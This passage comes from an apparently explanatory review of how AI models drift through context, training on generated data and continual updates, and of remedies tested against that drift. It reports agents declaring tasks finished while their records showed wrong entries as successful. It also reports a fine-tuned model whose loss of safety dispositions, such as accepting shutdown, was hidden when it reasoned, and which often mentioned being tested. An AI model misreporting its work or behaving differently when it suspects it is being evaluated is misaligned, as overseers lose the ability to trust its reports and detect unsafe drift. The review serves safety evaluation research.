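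Δⱼ ← (1 − wⱼ) Δⱼ + Aⱼ

where wⱼ is between 0 and 1 and Aⱼ is an average of the writer's proposed values, each weighted by how strongly the writer wants to apply it. The patch can't grow without limit if the proposed values are bounded. Like a change in the weights, it affects every new session in which the model uses it, but clearing it restores the original model.

The patch stores vectors tied to short sequences of tokens, which limits what the model can recall. In a small prototype, the model answered questions about all 16 stored facts when the questions used the wording from training. When Wu paraphrased the questions, it answered 2, the same number as with an empty patch.

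For the large model, Wu measured drift as the relative change in internal representations while the patch absorbed 35,000 examples from seven grammar tasks in turn. An earlier experiment had used gradient steps to change the same table:

| Measure | Written into the patch | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on earlier tasks after learning them | −0.26 points | −7.29 points |
| Change in representations of earlier tasks | 17.9% | 39.2% |
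| Change in representations of general inputs | 32.8% | 20.75% |
| Correct answers at the end | 125 of 448 | 255 of 448 |

The patch caused little forgetting largely because the model had learned so little. Writing a task's examples into the patch didn't raise accuracy on that task, and across the seven tasks the number of correct answers fell by 12. News reports provide better evidence of storage. After Wu stored an earlier report about an event in the patch, the model predicted a later report about the same event slightly better than it did with an empty patch or one holding a report about a different event.

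Much of the drift came from eight rows for common formatting sequences. Every example touched these rows, and they had grown to 4 to 12 times their original size. Setting their patches to zero removed over 98% of the drift on mathematical inputs at the layer where the table enters the network, but it also removed the improvement in the model's predictions on those inputs. With ordinary weights, an engineer has no comparably precise way to find the source of a change.

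### A test that separates the causes

When an agent has both new weights and a long history, a developer can separate their effects by testing every combination. The test needs the old weights, the new weights, a clean context, and a saved copy of the accumulated context, including the memory. The same copy has to go to both versions of the model. Suppose the developer measures how often each combination takes an unsafe action on the same 1,000 test tasks. All the numbers here are invented:

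| Weights | Clean context | Accumulated context |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 8% |
| New | 5% | 31% |

The rate has risen by 29 percentage points, from 2% to 31%. With the old weights, the accumulated context adds 6 points. In a clean context, the new weights add 3. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 11%. The remaining 20 points are an interaction:

(31 − 5) − (8 − 2) = 20

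The new weights have made the agent more sensitive to its history. In the toy model of self-conditioning, P(error) = a + b·f, training has raised a from 2% to 5% and b·f from 6% to 26%. A test in clean contexts would measure only the 3-point increase in a. The standard error of the interaction is about 1.9 points with 1,000 independent tasks in each cell, and would be about 6 points with 100.

An interaction also makes it misleading to assign each cause a share of the increase. Clearing the context lowers the rate from 31% to 5%, and restoring the old weights lowers it from 31% to 8%. These reductions of 26 and 23 points add up to 49, although the total increase was only 29, because either repair removes the interaction's effect and the sum therefore counts it twice.

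The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured as differences or as multiples. If the accumulated context and the new weights each triple an initial rate of 2%, the rate is 6% with either one alone and 18% with both. Adding the two separate increases would give only 10%, so the interaction is 8 percentage points, but there is none if effects are measured as multiples. In the main example, the accumulated context multiplies the rate by 4 with the old weights and by more than 6 with the new ones, so there is an interaction on both scales.

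The four cells can't show why the new weights behave differently. To find out whether generated data are responsible, the developer returns to the old weights and repeats the training, replacing every generated example with one from people on the same task. The number of examples and the training settings stay the same. Suppose this retrained model has the following rates:

| Weights | Clean context | Accumulated context |
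|---|---|---|
| Retrained without generated data | 4% | 12% |

In a clean context, 2 of the 3 added points remain, so most of that small decline would have happened with either kind of data. The interaction falls from 20 points to (12 − 4) − (8 − 2) = 2. Generated data therefore account for most of the agent's greater sensitivity to its history. To establish model collapse, the developer would have to repeat the comparison over several rounds and find that the damage builds up. The developer would also have to run each kind of training more than once, since two runs on the same data can produce different models.

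The saved context also limits the test, because the changed agent may have written notes in it that the old one never would have. The test therefore measures how each version reacts to that history, but not how likely each is to create it.

Wu used the same crossed design to compare two versions of the writer network. One had learned to read new text without looking at the patch, and the other had learned to take the current patch into account. At test time, Wu ran each version in both ways. These were the improvements in prediction from the stored text, in nats per token, with no other articles written in between:

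| Writer's weights | Ignores the patch | Reads the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0668 | 0.0626 |
| Retrained to read the patch | 0.0560 | 0.0517 |

The interaction is (0.0517 − 0.0560) − (0.0626 − 0.0668) = −0.0001, which is practically zero, and Wu found no statistically clear interaction in any of the comparisons. The retraining changed the writer's behaviour regardless of how it ran at test time. This example concerns a memory component, not an agent's safety, but it shows that researchers can run such a test on a large model.

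### Drift that reasoning hid

A crossed test can still miss a change in the weights if the model's answers don't show it. Kaplan (2026) reports an example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Dispositions here are a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown or turning down power it doesn't need. The main test of self-interest has 30 questions, each worded six ways. A second model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the share classified as aligned.

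To calibrate the test, Kaplan first had each model answer every question twice. The two sets of answers from the same model differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points with reasoning switched on, and 6.5 to 8 points with it off. Kaplan then fine-tuned this model on 6,000 medical answers, some of which were subtly harmful. The reference was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of training in general. The share of aligned answers changed as follows, in percentage points:

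| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering, but its internal representations had moved 71% of the way towards those of the model trained only on harmful answers. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

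Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% level, allowing the model up to 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 20.9 points to 4.7. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, the drift also seemed to shrink, but by about half as much. The model showed little sign of reaching bad conclusions and then concealing them, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

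One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence on the answer. Training on the same advice with reasoning included would help distinguish between them. In either case, developers should run the crossed test with reasoning on and off, because two sets of weights can look identical in one setting and differ by 30 points in the other.

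Kaplan also put harmful advice in the context instead of the training data. Before each question, the original Qwen3.5-9B read 100 medical exchanges in which it appeared to have given harmful answers. Its score on self-interest stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, whereas training on harmful advice alone had lowered the score by 12.1 points. The amounts weren't comparable, as the model read 100 examples in context but trained on 6,000. With the harmful examples in its context, the model also mentioned being tested in 75% of its reasoning, compared with 11–15% normally, and sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, which had hidden most of the drift caused by training, so the harmful context might still have an effect with reasoning off.

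## Trials of remedies for each process

In-context drift comes from the text a model reads, so the obvious remedies change that text. Their success depends on what the model needs from its history, and on whether the history still matches the files and databases the agent has changed.

### Shorter histories, self-checks and votes

Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies on their running-sum task. One was a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows.

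A window suits this task because the latest total summarizes all the earlier turns. At turn 80, the model needs only the dictionary, the total after turn 79 and the new word. Dropping older turns removes mistakes the model might imitate without removing anything it needs. But if the total is already wrong by 10, the words needed for a recount are gone, and every later total will be wrong by 10 as well. A window also fails when the answer depends on something far back. In Serval's ledger task, for example, the model has to detect repeated codes, and with a window of 20 records it would miss every repeat at a longer distance.

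Prompting models to check themselves, by recalculating the whole sum at each turn before adding the new values, gave mixed results. Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step, did better in the early turns. But the checks used many more tokens, so these models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models, which hardly self-conditioned on this task, gained almost nothing. They often failed at the check, sometimes because they made arithmetic errors in the recalculation.

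Sinha and colleagues tested majority voting by having Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times without written reasoning and taking the most common answer. Voting used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have, but it improved accuracy only slightly, far less than reasoning did. This is probably because all the votes came from the same history. If each of three answers is wrong with probability 0.2 and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 0.104, but if a faulty history leads all three to the same wrong answer, the probability stays at 0.2. Voting worked better for Cheng and colleagues, whose model made each attempt without the earlier ones in context.

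### Correcting the record or making it look clean

Serval's repeated reminders of the true count worked by adding correct information rather than removing the error. This difference matters more for an agent that acts on the world, because deleting a mistake from the transcript doesn't undo its effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved agents' transcripts together with the exact state of their environments, so they could change either the transcript or the environment, leave the other as it was, and let a new model continue.

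In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers took 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each moment with four versions of the transcript. The wrong value was still in the grid every time. The recovery score is the share of the next few unfinished squares (usually three) that hold the right value at the end.

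| Transcript | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a true note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Falsified, so that the agent seems to have entered the right value | 44% |

The true note helped and the falsified record did harm, although both contain the right value. If models simply copied values they could see, the falsified record would have done better than the unedited one. One explanation is that a model uses the transcript as a list of what remains to be done, so it doesn't return to a square that the record shows as finished. This can explain only part of the loss from the falsified record, because about two thirds of that loss occurred in other squares.

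The note's advantage is limited in practice because someone has to know the right value. In a further test, a note that flagged the error without correcting it had no clear effect. Most of the gain from the correcting note was in the one square it named. The two edits also differ in source as well as truth, since the note came from the user and the falsified entry appeared as the agent's own action. To separate these factors, Pakhomov and colleagues would need to test a false note from the user and a true correction inside the record.

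Their other experiment varied the world as well. On 65 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then either kept the change or reversed it, and showed the next model a message that the step had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks the two models completed:

| Message in the transcript | Change absent from database | Change present in database |
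|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A success message lowered completion by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when the change was present. This 27-point interaction has the same form as the one in the crossed test of weights and contexts, and it was clearly positive in six of eight models. False failure messages also led to repeated actions. On tasks where the original step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message and in 4% after a true success message. The two messages also differed in wording, which may explain part of the effect.

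Such mismatches also arise without editing. In the runs that supplied the grid experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that the agent's record showed as successfully entered. A program that summarises long transcripts could preserve or create such a mismatch, but Pakhomov and colleagues edited single entries and didn't test a real summariser. Some repair systems rewind the transcript and the environment together so that they still agree. This works for files and databases with saved states, but not for emails already sent.

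### Deleting a failed call

Deleting failed tool calls from the transcript was the worst option in Gumaan's trial, even though deleting a failed call that changed nothing can't create a mismatch between the transcript and the world. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, attempted 24 office tasks in up to six steps each and always chose its most likely output.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
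|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it, with the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep it, and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete it | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replace it with a description that doesn't quote it | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep it, and block the same text from being generated | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Replace it and block it | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The block works during sampling. If the model has repeated all but the last token of a failed call, the program sets the probability of that last token to zero. The model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way.

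Stopping repetition did not make the agent more successful, since a model can avoid its old mistake and make a new one. Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved four more tasks with that instruction. Gumaan doesn't try to explain this gain.

These results seem to conflict with Gumaan's other experiment, in which a failed call in the context made the model more likely to write that call. The results probably differ because of who chose the call. In that experiment, Gumaan wrote the failing calls, and the models would almost never have produced them without seeing them first. In the office tasks, the model had chosen the call itself, and it chose it again after the deletion.

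Evidence from a larger model suggests that random sampling doesn't vary the retry reliably enough to solve the problem. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. At 300 points in the model's runs, they sampled the next action eight times with the latest completed call in the context and eight times without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when it was in the context and in 48.8% when it wasn't.

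Shortening the history had a similar effect over whole tasks. With the full history, 29% of runs had at least one loop, meaning a repeated call that returned the same result. The share rose to 57% when the model summarised its history about every 4,096 tokens, and to 65% when the program cut off older text. The latest message in these tasks doesn't show what the agent has already tried, whereas the latest total in a running sum is all the model needs from earlier steps.

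### Keeping, choosing and detecting training data

Remedies for model collapse act on a dataset instead of a context. Xie and Hu write the training mixture in round t as

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ p(· | θₜ)

where D₀ is the distribution of human data and λₜ the share of generated data. Retaining real data keeps λₜ below 1. If λₜ is 0.9 in every round, an item that appears once in 10,000 human texts still appears at least once in 100,000 training texts, however badly the models have lost it. A dataset of a million texts would contain about ten copies. With λₜ = 1, nothing puts a lost item back.

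Accumulating data is the best-tested version of this remedy, and it kept the average loss bounded in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. But bounded average loss doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive, and ten copies of a rare case may be too few for a model to learn from. Xie and Hu suggest watching for early signs of trouble, such as fewer distinct phrases, higher probabilities for common tokens and worse results on rare subjects.

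Filtering selects the generated examples that are most useful for training. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small network to do this for simple statistical distributions. If e is the error of the current estimate, the network learns to choose examples that give a new error satisfying

e_newᵀ P e_new ≤ (1 − c(e)) · eᵀ P e

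where P sets how much each parameter counts and c(e) is between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, this adds a pull towards the truth to what was a random walk. Suppose only the mean is unknown and the filter removes 19% of the squared error in each generation, while sampling adds 1/n. The expected squared error then levels off at about 5.3/n. Without the filter, it reaches 100/n after 100 generations.

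Han and colleagues report that the filter prevented collapse with a fixed sample size, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. It assumes that the sampling noise shrinks to zero over the generations, which requires samples to grow, if only slowly. With a fixed size, the error in the example stays bounded but doesn't vanish. No filter can select a rare case that the model has stopped generating. This filter also needs examples already labelled as good, and it pulls the estimate towards whatever those examples imply, including their errors.

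Verification checks each generated example with a test, a proof checker or a person. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent is a tested example, since it improved while training on its own attempts after outside graders had scored them. The quality of the resulting data depends on the task as well as on the checker. If a share g of the answers is right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

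(1 − g) f / (g·a + (1 − g) f)

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 10% of the answers it accepts are wrong when half of all answers are correct, but 50% are wrong when only a tenth are correct. Errors therefore make up a much larger share of the accepted answers on hard problems. Checking for correctness also does nothing to preserve variety among correct answers.

All three methods are easier to use when the developer knows which data are generated. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator puts into its output, can show this, but only if the generator's developer added them. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, try to detect generated text without such help. They measure three features of a body of text: the variety of its words, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about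 how predictable each document is. With f for these features, and μ and Σ for their mean and covariance in human text, the score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

A high score means that the combination of features would be unusual for human text. In tests on four generators, a generated document scored higher than a human one 82% to 96% of the time, even when none of the scoring models came from the generator's family. These tests used 12 human and 12 generated documents per generator. A threshold set from only 15 reference documents wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts, although the target was 5%. With a separate calibration set of 100 documents, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7% for all six kinds of text.

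Being able to detect generated text doesn't show that removing it helps. Myakala and colleagues put eight invented facts into a small dataset that was 70% generated, removed the parts the detector scored highest, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. A model trained on the full dataset already learned all or nearly all the facts, so removing generated text could hardly improve recall. Removing 75% of the data also removed some of the documents containing the facts, and the model recalled fewer facts. None of the generated text came from repeated rounds of training, so the experiment provides little evidence about model collapse.

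It may also be better not to remove everything a detector finds, since a training mixture with one third rephrased text was better than web text alone in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Word variety tracked contamination best in one of the SynthSentry tests, but collapse doesn't always reduce it. In Liu's GPT-2 chain, vocabulary within a passage became more varied over the generations. The combined score might catch such text because it counts departures in either direction, but a simple filter for repetitive vocabulary would miss it.

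### Replaying old data and protecting important weights

Replay, the most direct remedy for forgetting, adds examples from earlier tasks to each new round of training. The update then includes a gradient for the old loss as well as the new one. Penalties on changing important weights have a similar purpose but don't require the old data during the new training. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

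L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* are the weights after the old task A. Each Fᵢ measures how strongly that task depends on weight i, and the developer has to calculate it before discarding the data.

The penalty approximates the old loss, so in simple cases it has the same effect as replay. In the one-weight model of forgetting, replay with 10% old data leads to w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.405 on the old task. A penalty with F = 1 and λ = 1/9 gives the same result.

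When the two tasks share a solution, the importance values affect whether training reaches it. In the two-weight example, task A depends only on w₁. With importance values F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0, training on task B ends at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. If the penalty treats the weights equally and λ = 1, training ends at (1/3, 1/3), with a loss of 0.056 on each task. A penalty that ignores importance therefore protects the old ability less and also makes the new one harder to learn.

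*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) says that both methods have had considerable success in reducing forgetting, but neither guarantees anything about the updated model. Both also depend on what the old data contain. If a developer replays mathematics problems, or calculates importance from them, the procedure does not specifically protect the model's refusals of harmful requests.

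### Choosing gentler examples

Bach and colleagues used their finding about large gradients to develop a method that needs no safety data. From each batch of training examples, they discard those whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%. They then calculate the gradient of each remaining example and train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size.

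With a fifth of the data, this method greatly reduced the loss of safety compared with a random fifth. A further test on Qwen3-4B varied how much of the data they kept:

| Training examples | Harmful requests carried out | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 10% | 2.7% | 59.3% |
| Selected 20% | 6.0% | 58.1% |
| Selected 40% | 5.5% | 57.1% |
| Selected 60% | 6.6% | 57.2% |

The rate was 11.8% with a random fifth and 16.6% with all the data. The selected 60% contains three times as many examples as the random fifth but did less damage, so a smaller amount of training can't explain the whole benefit. The role of gradients is also in doubt, because the loss filter first removes about 32% of a batch, and the gradient step then discards only about one in eight of the remaining examples to reach 60%. Removing examples with unusually high or low loss may therefore account for much of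 the benefit. A run with the loss filter alone would show whether it does.

The method reduces drift but doesn't set a limit on it. Bach and colleagues also measured how robust the models' safety was by shifting the models' weights in 100 random directions. Qwen2.5-7B kept 83% of its original robustness after training on examples with medium gradients and 73% after training on randomly chosen examples, so even the more careful update left the model's safety less able to withstand the next one.

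### Certified limits and earlier checkpoints

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace such sampling with a proof. They look for a region T of weight space that contains the current weights θ and in which every setting θ′ meets a requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ is a measure of failure, such as the error rate on an old task, and δ is its highest acceptable average. When training would put the weights outside T, a program moves them to the nearest point inside. The guarantee holds for any new data or training method. With several old tasks, the weights must stay in the region that all their certificates share.

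In the one-weight model, requiring a loss of at most 0.02 on task A limits the weight to the region from −0.2 to 0.2. Training on task B gives w = 1, and the program moves w back to 0.2. The loss on task A is then exactly 0.02, while the loss on task B is 0.32, down from 0.5 but far from zero. If the model already meets the requirement, a region containing only the current weights is safe, but it prevents all learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for the largest region they can certify. Finding the largest safe region is intractable for neural networks, so they restrict the search to simple shapes such as high-dimensional boxes.

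In the reported tests, the certified method avoided forgetting as well as or better than uncertified methods on image recognition, hate-speech classification and multilingual adaptation. The certificate covers only the requirement and the distribution of inputs that the developer specified. Because it rests on a finite sample of those inputs, it holds with high probability, not certainty. A certificate for accuracy on short questions does not cover an agent's behaviour after 200 steps, and a measure φ would be much harder to write for open-ended behaviour than for classifier accuracy.

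A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, without a theory of why the model changed. This reverses every change since the copy was made, including useful ones, and it restores the earlier system exactly if the developer also restores the program and settings around the model. It is hard to know when to do this. In Kaplan's experiments, training had changed a model considerably, but its answers looked normal as long as it reasoned first. A developer who tested it only with reasoning would have had no reason to restore the checkpoint.

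### Training an agent to break its loops

Chen and colleagues developed DeLoop because better handling of the context didn't stop agents from looping. Summaries that listed every earlier call still led to loops in at least 52% of runs. A program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result prevented the wasted action, but Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the program.

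DeLoop changes the weights instead. It finds a point x in a run where the agent repeated a call and got the same result. The repeated call is the rejected answer, y⁻. The first later action that is a different call and not itself a loop is the preferred answer, y⁺. Training then minimises

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π₀ is the original model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the new model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more than the original did. This is an existing method called direct preference optimisation. It needs no record of whether the agent solved the task, and 83% of the 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed.

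| Model, with summarised history | Runs with a loop, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The average run of Qwen3-8B also fell from 15 steps to fewer than 5, partly because the agent learned to finish earlier. When both versions received the same 250 histories, the share of repeated calls fell from 16% to 6%, while the share of actions that ended the task rose from 4% to 24%. The original recovery did not become more common. With a higher learning rate, loops almost disappeared (0.7%), but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19% of tasks. The loop rate alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

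This remedy treats an in-context problem by updating the weights, so it needs the same checks as any other training. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on programming, conversation and instruction following and found no clear loss. A version trained on several kinds of task looped less in four other environments, but its success rate fell in two of them, from 7.0% to 5.8% and from 3.5% to 1.5%. None of these tests measured refusals or other safety behaviour.

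Later training can also undo the repair. In a separate evaluation, fine-tuning the repaired model on solved tasks raised the loop rate from 6.5% to 29.7%, and another round of preference training lowered it to 2.3%. A developer who keeps updating the model after using DeLoop therefore has to keep testing for loops. If each new round trains on the latest model's own runs, the developer also has to check for a loss of variety, as with any training on generated data.

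### Which remedies carry over

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the effect, sometimes only in a small or artificial setting. "Inferred" means the entry follows from what the remedy changes.

| Remedy | In-context drift | Model collapse | Continual-learning drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session or shorter history | Tested: helps with a running sum, increases loops in tool use | Inferred: no effect on the dataset | Inferred: no effect on the weights |
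| True correction in the context | Tested: helps if someone knows the right value | Inferred: no effect unless the transcript becomes training data | Inferred: may help in one session, leaves the weights unchanged |
| Self-checking | Tested: mixed results | Inferred: misses errors the model can't recognise | Tested as a training reward: one model got worse |
| Majority voting | Tested: small gain | Inferred: favours common answers, so may reduce variety | Tested as a training reward: accuracy rose, then fell |
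| Retaining real data | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Tested: limits average loss | Inferred: helps only if the data cover the old ability |
| Learned filter | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Tested on simple distributions only | Inferred: helps only if it selects for old abilities |
| Outside verification | Inferred: can stop an error before it enters the context | Tested: one agent improved on its own graded attempts | Tested: checked answers alone didn't prevent forgetting |
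| Detecting and removing generated text | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Tested: detection works on a small scale, benefit not shown | Inferred: little effect, since human text can also cause forgetting |
| Replay of old data | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Inferred: helps if the old data are real, may harm if generated | Tested: reduces forgetting |
| Penalties on important weights | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Inferred: no protection for a new model trained from scratch | Tested: reduces forgetting |
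| Selecting medium gradients | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Inferred: may discard rare cases | Tested: reduces loss of safety |
| Certified update limits | Inferred: no effect on an open session | Inferred: limits one model, not its successors | Tested: protects the specified behaviour |
| Earlier checkpoint | Inferred: leaves transcripts and saved notes in place | Inferred: leaves the generated data in place | Inferred: reverses the drift and any gains |
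| Training on recoveries from loops | Tested: far fewer loops | Inferred: adds risk if repeated on the model's own runs | Tested: general skills held, later training undid part of the repair |

The coding agent with the wrong timeouts shows why so many entries are marked "no effect". Starting a new session does not undo what the agent learned from a monthly update. Adding human-written code to the training corpus does not remove an error from an open session, and restoring May's weights does not delete a saved note, which the older model can still read.

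Some remedies for continual-learning drift could worsen model collapse. Bach and colleagues' selection method discards examples with unusually high loss. This is reasonable when the aim is to change an existing model as little as possible, but rare and difficult cases often have high loss too. A developer who applied the rule in every round of training on generated text would remove some of these cases each time, which might speed up collapse even as it protected the model's refusals. On-policy training carries a similar risk. It protects old abilities by staying close to what the model already writes, so the training data lacks cases that the model no longer writes.
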